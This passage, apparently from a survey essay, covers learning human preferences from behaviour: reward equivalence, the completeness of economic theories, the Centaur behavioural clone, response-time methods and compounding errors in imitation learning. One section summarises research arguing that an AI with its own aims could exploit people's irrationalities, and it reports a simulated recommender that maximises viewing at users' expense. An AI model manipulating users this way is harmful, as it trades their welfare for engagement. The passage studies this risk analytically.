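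The weakness is specific to wording. When models trained on general conversation had to judge mathematics or code, the implicit ones did at least as well as the explicit ones. Razin and colleagues studied models trained on preferences, so their results don't directly test the reward that Li, Xu and colleagues take from pretraining. But they do weaken the argument that equivalent objectives produce equivalent models. Two rewards can match on every training example and differ on a paraphrase, because the way a network represents a reward restricts what it learns.

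### Where the equivalence stops

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that a clone of a soft-optimal person is enough to compare any two policies, provided the dynamics and the discount rate stay the same. Every reward that fits the person's behaviour differs from the true one by a shaping term, which adds the same amount c(s) to the value of every policy that starts in state *s*. The term therefore cancels when we subtract one policy's value from another's.

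This qualifies the advice from Tran and colleagues against using clones for welfare analysis. With the log-policy reward, the value of a 2-minute morning is 0 when both routes are open. If the park is shut, only the street remains, and the value falls to ln 0.2. The loss is ln 5, the same as in the two-weight model. But the clone can't convert this loss into minutes of walking, because the conversion needs a separate weight for time, and that weight came from restricting the reward.

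The guarantee ends when the dynamics change. The shaping term subtracts the value of c that the person could expect at the next state under the old dynamics. If the same action now leads somewhere else, each step leaves behind

γ (E_new[c(s′)] − E_old[c(s′)])

This no longer cancels, and it depends on c, but the demonstrations contain no information about c. Two rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well can then lead to different policies. Changing the discount rate causes the same problem, and so does trying to interpret the individual numbers in the reward.

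Economists deal with this by fixing part of the reward in advance. In John Rust's model of when to replace an engine, for instance, a reference action has a reward of zero in every state. If the dynamics are also known, only one reward fits a given policy. A researcher can estimate the policy with any cloning method and then find the reward by solving a linear equation. Reward inference then consists of a clone, a model of the environment and an assumption that must come from outside the demonstrations.

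The walker's two-weight model relied on an assumption of this kind, that the street's reward is zero every morning. If the walker enjoys the street more in sunshine, such a model will represent this as a dislike of the park on sunny days and fit the record just as well.

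## How much human behaviour a model of goals leaves out

The size of the remainder depends on which theory of the person we test. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, propose a way to measure it. They define a theory's completeness as

(naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest possible error)

The naive error is the error from a simple rule, such as guessing at random. The lowest possible error is the error left by a predictor that makes the best use of the measured inputs. A theory scores 0% if it does no better than the naive rule and 100% if it captures everything predictable from those inputs, even if most of the behaviour is unpredictable.

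The walker who uses the street on every fifth working day shows how a model's completeness depends on what the record contains. On mornings when the detour takes 2 minutes, a 50% guess has a loss of 1 bit a day and the two-weight reward model has a loss of 0.72 bits. If the record contains only the length of the detour, no predictor can do better than 0.72, so the model is 100% complete. If the record also contains the date, a clone can predict every morning, so the lowest possible loss is zero and the same model's completeness is (1 − 0.72)/(1 − 0), or 28%. The model's predictions are the same in both cases, but the 0.72 bits that count as noise in the first count as remainder in the second.

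### Lotteries, games and imaginary coins

Fudenberg and colleagues measured completeness on three laboratory tasks. In each task, many people had answered the same questions, so a lookup table could estimate the lowest possible error. The table is the simplest kind of behavioural clone because it predicts the average or most common answer to each question. The researchers tested the table and the theories on answers that they had not used for fitting.

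The first task used 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich. Each student considered 50 lotteries with two possible prizes and gave a certainty equivalent for each, meaning the lowest sure payment they would prefer to the lottery. The naive rule predicted that students would answer with the lottery's average payout. The theory was cumulative prospect theory, which has four adjustable numbers and in which people value gains and losses separately and act as if probabilities differed from the stated ones.

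The second task was to predict people's first move in unfamiliar two-player games with three moves each. The theory assumes that some players move at random, others choose the best reply to random play, and more sophisticated players reply to a mixture of the less sophisticated ones. In these games, its prediction was always the best reply to random play.

The third task was to predict the last of eight imaginary coin flips from the first seven. People recruited online wrote down the flips and tried to make them look random. The better of two theories held that people are more likely to write a tail after heads, and a head after tails.

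| Task | Naive error | Theory's error | Lowest possible error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing lotteries | 103.81 | 68.43 | 65.58 | 92% |
| Games where one move is clearly best against random play | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
| Games where no move is always worse than another | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Games where both players could gain a lot by departing from the theory's moves | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 68% |
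| Imaginary coin flips | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

The errors for games are shares of wrong predictions, and the others are average squared errors. An earlier draft, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019), gives some different figures. It reports 95% for prospect theory, but its formula leaves out the step that converts a lottery's value back into money. Its introduction also gives 24% for coin flips, but its results table gives 14%, which is the figure the errors imply.

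Even the 14% is a rough estimate, because the theory's gain over guessing is 0.0008 and the standard error of its score is 0.0007. A table with one row for each possible number of heads in the first seven flips achieves 59% of the possible improvement, so the low score comes partly from the choice of theory, and much of what the theory misses can be described simply.

### Why a high score stays in the laboratory

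The 92% measures how well prospect theory predicts the average answer to a lottery from its two prizes and a probability. About two-thirds of the naive error remains because students gave different answers to the same lottery, and a single prediction can't match them all.

Some of the differences between people are predictable. Fudenberg and colleagues sorted students into three groups by their answers to five lotteries, then predicted each group's answers to the other 45. The lowest possible error was about 55, compared with 66 for the undivided sample. Prospect theory, fitted to each group separately, was again nearly complete, at 96%. But when they calculated the original 92%, they had treated these differences as noise.

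A theory's score also depends on the questions used to test it. Fudenberg and colleagues found that the same theory scored 68% or 97% depending on which games they selected. They warn that prospect theory's score may not hold for other lotteries, and they cite mixed evidence on lotteries with three prizes.

Completeness is harder to measure in ordinary life, because nobody can build the lookup table. Each lottery in the Zurich data had about 179 answers, but most situations outside a laboratory never recur in exactly the same form. Researchers can use a machine-learning algorithm instead, but any pattern it misses makes the theory look more complete than it is. Laboratory questions also list the options and state the odds, whereas people usually have to notice their options and estimate the odds themselves, and a theory can be nearly complete for lottery prices without covering how they do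 either.

### What the theory says and what fitting adds

Fudenberg and colleagues set prospect theory's four adjustable numbers using the same students' answers to the same lotteries. Someone predicting behaviour in a new setting has only the theory and the values found in earlier studies. Einsiedler's *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) measures how well a theory does under these conditions. The method draws the adjustable numbers at random from a range of plausible values, based on a review of published estimates, and scores the predictions without fitting the theory to the new data.

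On the Zurich lotteries over gains, prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted. Expected utility theory, in which people weigh outcomes by their true probabilities but may value extra money less as they gain more, kept 85%. Disappointment aversion, in which people give extra weight to outcomes worse than they expected, kept 3%. Prospect theory still predicted best, because these percentages are shares of each theory's own fitted score.

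Einsiedler averages the errors over many random draws, so a wide spread of published estimates lowers the score even if the estimates are right on average. A forecaster who used a single central estimate might do better than the 66% suggests. More generally, the theories' formulas rule out little conceivable behaviour, while the published parameter values rule out most of what the formulas allow. Building some version of prospect theory into a machine therefore narrows its predictions only a little unless the machine also has the parameter values.

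Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, deals with flexibility differently, by treating each theory as a code for writing down the data. The description length of the data is

−log (likelihood under the theory's best settings) + log (sum of the best likelihoods over all possible data)

The first term is small when the theory fits the data well. The second is a penalty that grows with the range of data the theory could have fitted. Suppose there are eight possible outcomes and a theory can fit each of them perfectly. Its first term is zero, but the penalty is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Identifying one of eight outcomes without a theory also takes 3 bits, so this theory saves nothing.

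Cueva applied the measure to an experiment in which 96 people played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Players moved in turn, and each stated in advance whether they would cooperate if they moved first, if the other player had cooperated, and if the other player had defected. This gives eight possible plans, which take 3 bits a person to record without a theory. The table shows how much each theory shortened that record, and negative numbers mean the theory lengthened it. In the deterministic versions, people always choose the best plan under the theory, apart from an allowance for misses, while in the random-utility versions they are soft-optimal.

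| Theory | What the person cares about | Deterministic | Random-utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo oeconomicus* | Their own payoff | −16.7% | −5.5% |
| Altruism | Their own payoff and, to a lesser degree, the other player's | −40.1% | −24.4% |
| *Homo moralis* | Their own payoff, and what they would get if everyone acted as they do | −6.7% | +10.7% |
| Inequity aversion | Their own payoff, less a cost for being behind or ahead | −11.9% | −4.0% |
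| Conditional welfare | Both payoffs, with weights that depend on who is ahead | −16.1% | +0.2% |

Only *Homo moralis* shortens the record appreciably, and only when the model allows soft-optimal choices. The deterministic version allows three of the eight plans, and 55% of the subjects chose one of those three. A code based on this version takes more space than a plain list of the subjects' choices, although the version counts as a success by an older measure, the hit rate minus the share of outcomes the theory allows.

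The random-utility version of *Homo moralis* needs 2.68 bits per person. A code based only on how often people chose each plan would need about 2.29, not counting the bits needed to state those frequencies. *Homo moralis* therefore achieves about 45% of the available saving. The test is severe because Cueva's method fits each person separately and has only one plan per person to offset the penalty for flexibility, which accounts for nearly 2 of the 2.68 bits. A longer record of each person's choices would give the theories more chance to offset that penalty.

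Cueva also reanalysed the Zurich lotteries, where each student gave 50 answers. For 142 of the 179 students, the shortest description of their answers came from a model in which people value money in direct proportion to its amount but distort the probabilities. Full prospect theory gave the shortest description for only 15 students, and expected utility for 11.

The naive rule in the lottery task already describes someone who wants money, values every franc equally and makes no mistakes. Expected utility lets the value of a franc vary, and the 2019 draft put its completeness at only 11%, though with the same missing step in the formula. Most of prospect theory's 92% seems to come from its treatment of probabilities. If distorted probabilities belong to the planner, a model with the right goal and no biases leaves out most of what is predictable in these answers, while a simple goal combined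 with a suitable bias leaves out very little.

### A clone trained on ten million choices

Prospect theory covers one kind of decision. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried to predict behaviour in many kinds of psychology experiment with a single model. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, including 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants, and fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices. They computed the training loss only on the text that recorded participants' responses. Centaur is therefore a behavioural clone whose input is the experiment's instructions and everything the participant has seen and done so far.

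Binz and colleagues kept 10% of the participants out of training and compared Centaur with cognitive models that specialists had developed for particular tasks, including prospect theory and models of learning from reward. Centaur's average loss was 0.44, against 0.56 for the cognitive models and 0.58 for Llama without the fine-tuning. These losses mean that Centaur typically gave a probability of 64% to the choice a participant made, compared with 57% for the cognitive models and 56% for Llama. Centaur did better than the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments used for that comparison.

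Centaur also did well on some experiments that differed from its training data. In one task, people choose repeatedly among three options with unknown payoffs, and the training data had no version with exactly three. Centaur's loss was 0.42. The cognitive model's was 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 from guessing evenly.

The lowest possible loss for all these experiments is unknown, but it is no higher than Centaur's 0.44. If every choice had been between two options, guessing would give a loss of 0.69, and the cognitive models' completeness would be at most (0.69 − 0.56)/(0.69 − 0.44), or roughly half. Some experiments had more options, which would raise this limit. The comparison is also evidence about theories in general more than about models of goals, since some of the cognitive models describe how people sort objects into categories and don't include reward.

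The margin may also exaggerate what the cognitive models miss. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers normally fit such models to each participant and test them on that person's later choices. Testing them on new people puts them at a disadvantage. Centaur can pick up a new participant's habits from the earlier choices in its input, so part of its advantage may come from differences between people that a cognitive model could also have captured.

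Centaur's better predictions also don't make it a shorter description of the data. Its margin of 0.13 over the cognitive models would save about 2 million bits across all 10.7 million choices. Fine-tuning added parameters equal to 0.15% of Llama's 70 billion, and storing them at 16 bits each would take about 1.7 billion bits, without counting Llama itself. Other codes would be shorter, such as one that updates the model as it works through the choices, so this calculation doesn't establish Centaur's description length. But it does show why someone who wants a short account of human behaviour might prefer a theory that predicts less well.

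### Predicting a choice and simulating a person

Namazova and colleagues make a more basic objection, that a model can predict each choice well but still be unable to behave like a person. Suppose someone chooses the left-hand option 55 times, then the right-hand option 45 times because the better payoff has moved. The rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. If the rule generates the sequence itself, it chooses the same option all 100 times, whatever the payoffs.

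When researchers test prediction, they give the model the participant's real history before each choice. In a simulation, the model has to continue from its own earlier choices. Namazova and colleagues ran both tests on three tasks:

- In a reversal task, one option paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swapped halfway through. Centaur predicted choices better than the original Llama, but when it ran by itself it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. Llama's simulated behaviour was closer to the target.
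- In the horizon task, people explore an uncertain option more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur predicted choices about as well as a specialised learning model, but its simulated choices didn't show this effect.
- In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people have to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. This task wasn't in Centaur's training data. A specialised model outperformed Centaur at both prediction and simulation, and Centaur made many more errors than people do, both by keeping to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

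The reversal result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the choices came from a simple learning model, not from people. It shows that Centaur behaves differently from that model and doesn't fit the general finding that people and animals change their choices within several trials of a swap.

The horizon result appears to conflict with the original paper, in which Binz and colleagues also let Centaur continue from its own choices on this task. They reported that it performed about as well as people and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. However, they estimated how much each simulated participant valued information, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how often simulated participants chose the better option as the number of remaining choices changed. A simulation could match people on the first measure and fail on the second, so neither result settles whether Centaur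 explores as people do.

The card-sorting result is the most damaging, because it uses human data and concerns prediction as well as simulation. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur predicted behaviour well in several tasks outside its training data, including logical reasoning, but evidently this doesn't extend to every new task.

Even if Centaur's simulations were perfect, it might not explain anything. Namazova and colleagues compare it with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. They accept that a simulator of people could be useful in the same way, but say a model of cognition should also reveal the processes behind the behaviour. The lookup table for lotteries, for example, predicts the average price as well as anything can but does not explain any of the prices.

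Binz and colleagues offer some evidence that Centaur captures more than choices. People tend to respond more slowly when Centaur's prediction is more uncertain, and a statistical model based on this uncertainty accounted for 58% of the variation in response times, compared with 38% for the cognitive models. After fine-tuning, Centaur's internal activity also predicted brain scans better than Llama's did. These results suggest that Centaur has learned something about how people process a task, but they don't separate a participant's wants from habits or mistakes. Binz and colleagues propose using Centaur to help researchers develop better theories. A clone is well suited to this because it can show where a theory is missing something predictable.

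### Where the remainder is largest

Completeness measures the share of predictable behaviour that a theory captures, but not how much behaviour is predictable. Prospect theory misses 8% of what is predictable about lottery prices, or 2.7% of the naive error. The coin-flip theory misses 86%, but so little about the flips is predictable that this is only 2% of the naive error. By this measure, the most is left out in the games without an obvious best move, where the theory misses 12% to 15% of the naive error. The comparison is only approximate because some errors are measured in squared errors and others in wrong guesses.

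Theories predict choices best when people are told the stakes and one option is clearly better. In the coin task, the goal of looking random doesn't favour heads or tails on any particular flip, so habit has more influence on the choice. Much everyday behaviour is probably like this, since a person who wants to get to work can take many routes and walk each in many ways. In the games, people's choices depend on what they expect others to do and perhaps on how much they care about the other player. A cooperative move that the theory fails to predict might therefore reveal something about what people want, while a tendency to alternate heads and tails probably reveals nothing about it.

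## Whether the behaviour left out says anything about preferences

A predictable pattern that an agent model misses can have at least six sources. The table gives an example of each for the walker.

| Source | Example | Would discarding it lose something the walker cares about? | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | Takes the wrong path more often while on the phone | Not one by one, but their frequency is evidence of how strong a preference is | The walker turns back on noticing, and slips less when paying attention |
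| Habit | Takes the street every fifth working day out of routine | Sometimes, because the walker may like the routine or like not having to think | The pattern ends after a holiday, and the walker doesn't miss it |
| False belief | Avoids the park on Fridays, wrongly thinking it is shut | No, but a model that reads the avoidance as dislike gets the preference wrong | The route changes once somebody tells the walker the truth |
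| Missed constraint | Takes the street when the park gate is locked | No, with the same risk of misreading | A record of when the gate was open |
| Social norm | Keeps off the grass when other people are about | Often, because many people endorse the norms they follow | What the walker does alone, and whether the walker minds when others break the norm |
| A want the reward class can't express | Wants to go home by a different route from the morning's | Yes | Better predictions on new days once the model remembers the morning |

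A machine acting for the walker could safely forget the locked gate, but only after someone had taken it into account when interpreting the walker's choices. Norms, by contrast, matter because breaking them can harm other people. If someone keeps off the grass only to avoid disapproval, that person would lose nothing if a machine crossed it unseen, but the people who look after the grass would lose something. A model of one person's wants can therefore be right to leave out a norm and still be a poor guide to how to behave around other people.

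Habits are still the hardest case. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) favour resource rationality, which explains many apparent biases as a sensible use of limited time and attention. On this view, a habit saves the effort of planning. They suggest that the approach may also avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, because it favours explanations in which people pursue their goals with limited means. It does count against the explanation that the walker hates every route and takes it anyway. But it is still a normative assumption, and it doesn't tell us whether the walker follows the routine to save effort or because they enjoy it.

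### Mistakes that reveal a reward

Suppose a second walker has the same weights as the first but always takes the better route. This walker takes the park on every 2-minute morning and the street on every 5-minute morning, so the record shows only that the point of indifference lies between 2 and 5 minutes. The model could estimate it at 4.3 minutes for the first walker because that walker sometimes took the worse route.

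Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, investigated whether systematic biases can help in the same way. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation for a perfectly rational agent:

V(s) = max over a of E[ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

In words: take the best action, and add its immediate reward to the discounted value of wherever it leads. Each bias changes one part of the equation:

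- Softening the maximum gives a soft-optimal agent.
- Distorting the probabilities of the next state gives optimism, pessimism or an illusion of control. These can stand for false beliefs.
- Passing the reward through a curve that flattens large amounts and can exaggerate losses gives a bias like those in prospect theory.
- Replacing the sum of present and future reward with something closer to the larger of the two gives an agent that cares mostly about the best moment.
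- Changing the discounting, or stopping the calculation after a few steps, gives short-sightedness.

Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward, which they needed to check the learner's answers. They built 20 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions each, and allowed 64 possible rewards. The learner knew the agent's bias and its strength, watched up to 30 steps at a time, and calculated the exact probability of each possible reward. With 30 steps, every bias except the one based on prospect theory had at least one strength at which the learner did better than with a rational agent, and optimism helped most.

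Biases can help an observer infer preferences, because a rational agent often behaves the same way under different rewards. In one small grid, a rational agent walks around a hole to reach a large reward, whether a smaller reward nearby is worth 1 or nothing. An agent that looks only five steps ahead takes the smaller reward if it is worth anything, so an observer can tell the two cases apart from its path.

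The effect also appeared in a driving simulation with four possible rewards. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four. The learner's loss was 1.383, hardly better than the 1.386 (ln 4) it would get by treating all four as equally likely. When the drivers planned only three steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake. The loss fell to 0.690, about what the learner would get by ruling out two of the four rewards.

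Chan and colleagues also prove that in some environments a rational policy carries no information about the reward, while a soft-optimal policy identifies it completely. This can happen when all the possible rewards favour the same action, but by different margins. A rational agent always takes that action, whereas a soft-optimal agent takes it more often when the margin is larger.

These gains depend on knowing the bias. When the learner assumed that a biased agent was soft-optimal, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. In the grid, for example, it would conclude that a short-sighted agent liked the nearby reward almost as much as the distant one, even though the agent hadn't looked far enough to see the distant one. The learner often did much better when it knew the type of bias, even without knowing its strength.

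The comparison favours irrationality because it uses each bias at the strength that most helped inference, and many other strengths made inference harder. Real people also have a mixture of biases that nobody specifies for the learner in advance.

### How long people take to choose

Most records of choices leave out how long the person took to choose. As *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* points out, someone picks option A over option B whether they value it twice as much or ten times as much. But stronger preferences tend to produce faster choices, so the time taken helps to tell these cases apart.

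The drift-diffusion model, which is standard in psychology, explains why. While someone is deciding, evidence builds up as a quantity that wanders at random but drifts towards the better option. The speed of the drift, v, is the difference in utility between the options. The person chooses when the evidence reaches a threshold, a, on one side or the other. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the resulting formulas:

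probability of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av), or a² if v = 0

The first formula is the soft-optimal rule, so the model agrees with the usual one if we ignore the times. With a threshold of 1, it gives these figures:

| Difference in utility | Chance of choosing the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
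| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Doubling the difference from 2 to 4 hardly changes the choices. Over a hundred decisions, we would expect about two choices of the worse option when the difference is 2 and none when it is 4. But the average decision time falls by almost half, which is much easier to detect.

Decision times can also separate strong preferences from caution. A careful person with a threshold of 2 and a utility difference of 1 chooses the better option 98.2% of the time, as does someone with a threshold of 1 and a difference of 2, but the careful person takes four times as long. For a similar reason, the walker's choices couldn't determine the absolute size of the weights, but decision times could if the model were right. The model sets the noise in the evidence by convention, so comparing people this way assumes that their evidence is equally noisy.

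Experiments support the link between faster choices and stronger preferences. In *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, people making social decisions answered faster when the estimated difference in utility between the options was larger, with or without time pressure. The link was much weaker when they had to wait before answering, probably because many had decided before they could answer. However, a fast choice isn't necessarily an intuitive one. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* found no difference in speed between selfish and generous choices after controlling for strength of preference.

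Response times are especially useful when a record combines many people's choices. Suppose one person in three prefers X to Y by 4 and the other two prefer Y by 1. On average X is better by 0.67, but with a threshold of 1 people choose X only 41% of the time. A method that uses only choices and assumes everyone has the same preferences would wrongly rank Y above X.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, correct this by giving quick choices more weight. They prove that with enough data their method finds the true average preference, even if people are anonymous and each makes only one choice. The proof assumes that everyone follows the drift-diffusion model with the same threshold, which the method estimates from the response times.

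They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. They tried to recover the average person's weights on money and delay from anonymous samples of these choices. They scored the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions. With samples of 5,000, the method scored about 0.998, while the choice-only method levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The angle between the two sets of weights was about 4 degrees for the method and between 6 and 7 degrees for the choice-only method.

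This is a modest gain on an easy problem with two weights. Echenique and colleagues also had to estimate the target from each participant's choices, so the test doesn't compare either method with what people truly wanted. Evidence from larger problems mostly relies on simulated response times. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares response times only within groups, such as one person's answers, because some people are slower than others. It matched a choice-only method with 61% to 83% of the data.

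Decision times would help explain part of the walker's fifth-day pattern. If the walker decides faster on those mornings than on others, the exception is unlikely to be a slip or a choice between nearly equal options. It could still be a visit or a habit, since people act quickly on both.

### Whether preferences cover everything people value

In the revealed-preference tradition, a person's preferences are whatever their choices show. In the strictest version, every choice reflects a preference, so a walker who takes the street on the fifth day preferred the street that day. In practice, researchers fit a fairly simple utility function and treat departures from it as error.

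This approach is attractive mainly because it needs no theory of what goes on in people's heads. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, for instance, require preferences to be consistent, whatever the motives behind them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that the approach has been enormously successful in economics but reject the idea that utility functions capture what people value.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, in part, that people's values don't always share a scale. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at serious risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may think that neither option is better and that the two aren't equally good either. A utility function has to rank one option above the other or give them equal value. If the options were exactly equal, a small bonus for one would make it better, but the person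 may be just as undecided after the bonus. Their paper cites experiments that found gaps of this kind in people's preferences.

A defender of revealed preference can reply that the person still has to live somewhere, and that the eventual choice reveals a trade-off, though someone who has to pick may not want a machine to apply that trade-off for them elsewhere. A better reply is that continued hesitation is weak evidence of a gap in preferences, because a small bonus would also change a soft-optimal planner's odds only slightly. Distinguishing a gap from soft-optimal choice would take many similar choices, and people rarely choose a country more than once or twice.

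The walker's weight for the park also doesn't show the reason for the preference, which could be the quiet or the trees. That reason determines whether the walker still wants to go if a funfair opens there. The defender can replace "park" with separate features for quiet and trees, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that many values aren't observable features. Whether an action is helpful, for instance, depends on what the other person is trying to do. They propose a three-stage model of decisions in which people judge the options by each value separately, weigh the values against each other where they can, and then act.

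A utility function could include all of this, since it can contain an estimate of someone else's goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a function with so few restrictions can fit any behaviour, just as an unrestricted reward can, and may be impossible to compute. But they accept that any useful alternative also has to be compact.

Much of the dispute is therefore about which structure to build into a model. But relying on choices alone has a drawback whichever structure we use, because two walkers with identical records may like the park for different reasons. The quickest way to find out why they like it is to ask them.

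### The case for discarding it

Even if the behaviour left out is informative, giving a machine that information may be unwise. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) argues that a system with its own aims is safer if it knows what people want than if it knows how they go wrong. A system that knows only people's preferences has to offer them something of value to get what it is after, while one that knows only their irrationalities can exploit them and give nothing back. A system that knows a person's whole policy is less safe than the first and safer than the second. By this ranking, a behavioural clone is more dangerous than a reward function, because a clone is a model of the policy.

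They illustrate the argument with a system that recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000. Each video has five features related to preferences, such as genre, and five that exploit irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. Each user has ten matching numbers. If D_pref and D_irr are the distances between the video and the user on the two sets of features, then

probability of watching to the end = exp(−D_pref² − D_irr²)

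user's reward for watching = 10 − 100 × D_pref²

A reward of zero stands for whatever else the user would have done with the time. The system optimises only for getting the user to watch the whole video.

Gorman and Armstrong averaged the results over 150 simulated users. A system given all ten numbers succeeded about 77% of the time but left users worse off, with an average reward of about −2.4. A system given none of them started below 40% and improved as it learned. Systems given only the preferences or only the irrationalities were equally successful, but the one given the preferences did less harm at first. A system that always chose the video the user would like best succeeded only about 46% of the time but gave users an average reward of about +3.

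The success rates are equal because the formula treats preferences and irrationalities identically. The harm depends on the numbers chosen for the user's reward. An average of −2.4 implies that D_pref² was typically about 0.13, just above the break-even point of 0.1. If users broke even at 0.15 instead, the same recommendations would leave them better off on average. A larger catalogue would also help, because the system could find videos that matched both sets of features more closely.

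There is some evidence that the mechanism is real. Gorman and Armstrong cite an experiment in which people clicked more because they couldn't find what they were looking for, so a system that maximised clicks would have made their experience worse. The experiment shows that engagement can diverge from satisfaction, but not how often or by how much.

The model also suggests that starting a system without information about users' irrationalities protects them only temporarily. The system that started with only users' preferences learned their irrationalities from what they watched, and its recommendations became steadily worse for them. All the systems that maximised viewing converged on the same harmful behaviour, whatever information they started with. The system that served users well had a different objective.

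Armstrong (2022), in *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, extends the claim to AIs "at all power and alignment levels". The claim is less convincing for a system that is trying to help. For instance, if the walker overestimates the extra minutes, a helper has to know this to recommend the right route. Gorman and Armstrong worry about such systems mainly during development, when they may already be able to manipulate people but don't yet have the right goals.

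Their advice is to have machines learn values directly rather than deduce them from behaviour using a model of biases. Developers who have only demonstrations can't follow it, because they can't infer preferences without some model of the biases. They could use such a model while fitting the reward and then give the finished system only the reward. This would keep the biases out of the system at first, but it would also leave out any norms and wants that the reward couldn't express. A system that kept observing people could also learn the biases again.

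## How clones and inferred rewards fare when conditions change

A system that has learned from demonstrations usually has to act in situations that differ from the recorded ones. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. The 8-minute detour was a mild case, because only the number of minutes was new. Shifts that do more damage come about in three ways:

- The clone makes a mistake, which takes it to a situation the person never met.
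- A cue that accompanied the right action in the demonstrations stops accompanying it.
- The dynamics change, so a familiar action leads somewhere new.

### When one mistake leads to others

Unlike mislabelling a photograph, which doesn't affect how a program labels the next one, a bad turn by a clone steering a car changes what the camera sees and makes further mistakes more likely. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that a clone's losses can therefore grow with the square of the task's length.

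Suppose a task has T steps, and a step that goes wrong costs at most 1. Let ε_t be the chance that the clone departs from the person's action at step t, measured in the situations the person meets, and let ε be the average of these chances. Until its first mistake, the clone is exactly where the person would be, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε_t. After that, the clone may be somewhere unlike anything in the record, and in the worst case it gets every later step wrong too. A first mistake therefore costs at most T, which gives

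extra cost ≤ T × (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) = T × Tε = T²ε

With a mistake rate of 1 in 10,000, the limit is 1 for a 100-step task and 100 for a 1,000-step task.

The quadratic growth can occur. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example by Kääriäinen, and the same arithmetic applies to a walker who strictly alternates between park and street. A clone learns to choose the opposite of the previous day's route but slips on 1% of days. If it is told the walker's real route each day, it makes 1 wrong prediction in 100 days. If it has to continue from its own predictions, a single slip makes them all wrong until it slips again. The expected number of wrong days is then about 0.5 in the first 10, 1.9 in the first 20 and 29 in the first 100. Centaur's failures in simulation also appeared only when it had to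 continue from its own choices.

The harm a slip does depends on the purpose of the route. If the walker only wants variety, a slip spoils just one day, because the clone goes on alternating. If the park gate is open only on alternate days, a slip makes the clone arrive at a locked gate on every park visit until it slips again. Ross and colleagues measure this difference with a number *u*, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the person takes over immediately afterwards. A policy that errs at rate ε in the situations it reaches on its own has an extra cost of at most uTε. When people can recover quickly from any mistake, *u* is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T.

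DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is a method for achieving a low error rate in the situations a clone reaches when it acts. The clone acts, a person says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the engineer adds these answers to the data and retrains the clone. After enough rounds, the data include the situations that the clone's own mistakes lead to. DAgger did better than earlier methods on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. It needs a person available to answer, so it can't be applied to an existing record alone.

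### Why longer tasks need not be harder to clone

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that ordinary cloning can avoid the quadratic growth. They studied the log-probability objective that the walker's clone used, and they counted whole demonstrations instead of steps.

Let *q* be the chance that the clone and the person disagree at least once during the task. If they never disagree, they earn the same reward. Otherwise, the clone earns at most R less than the person, where R is the largest total reward the task offers. The clone's expected loss is therefore at most R × *q*. The value of *q* is the same whether we measure it along the person's path or the clone's, because the two paths are identical up to the first disagreement.

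The log-probability objective suits this way of counting because the log-probability of a demonstration is the sum over its steps. Maximising it fits the distribution of entire demonstrations. Suppose there are |Π| candidate policies and *n* demonstrations, and the person always does the same thing in the same situation. With probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

With a million candidate policies and 10,000 demonstrations, we can be 95% confident that the clone loses at most 1.4% of R, however many steps the task has.

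The two results are consistent because they hold different quantities fixed. Ross and Bagnell fix the mistake rate per step and let the task get longer. Foster and colleagues fix the number of demonstrations, and longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from. If the share of demonstrations with a mistake stays at *q*, and each of those contains about one mistake, then ε is about q/T. T²ε then becomes Tq, which grows only in proportion to T. If the reward per step can be as high as 1, R equals T and the two formulas match. If the total reward is fixed, such as 1 for arriving, the loss doesn't grow with T.

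This favourable result depends on three assumptions about the person and the candidate policies:

- The person's real policy is one of the candidates.
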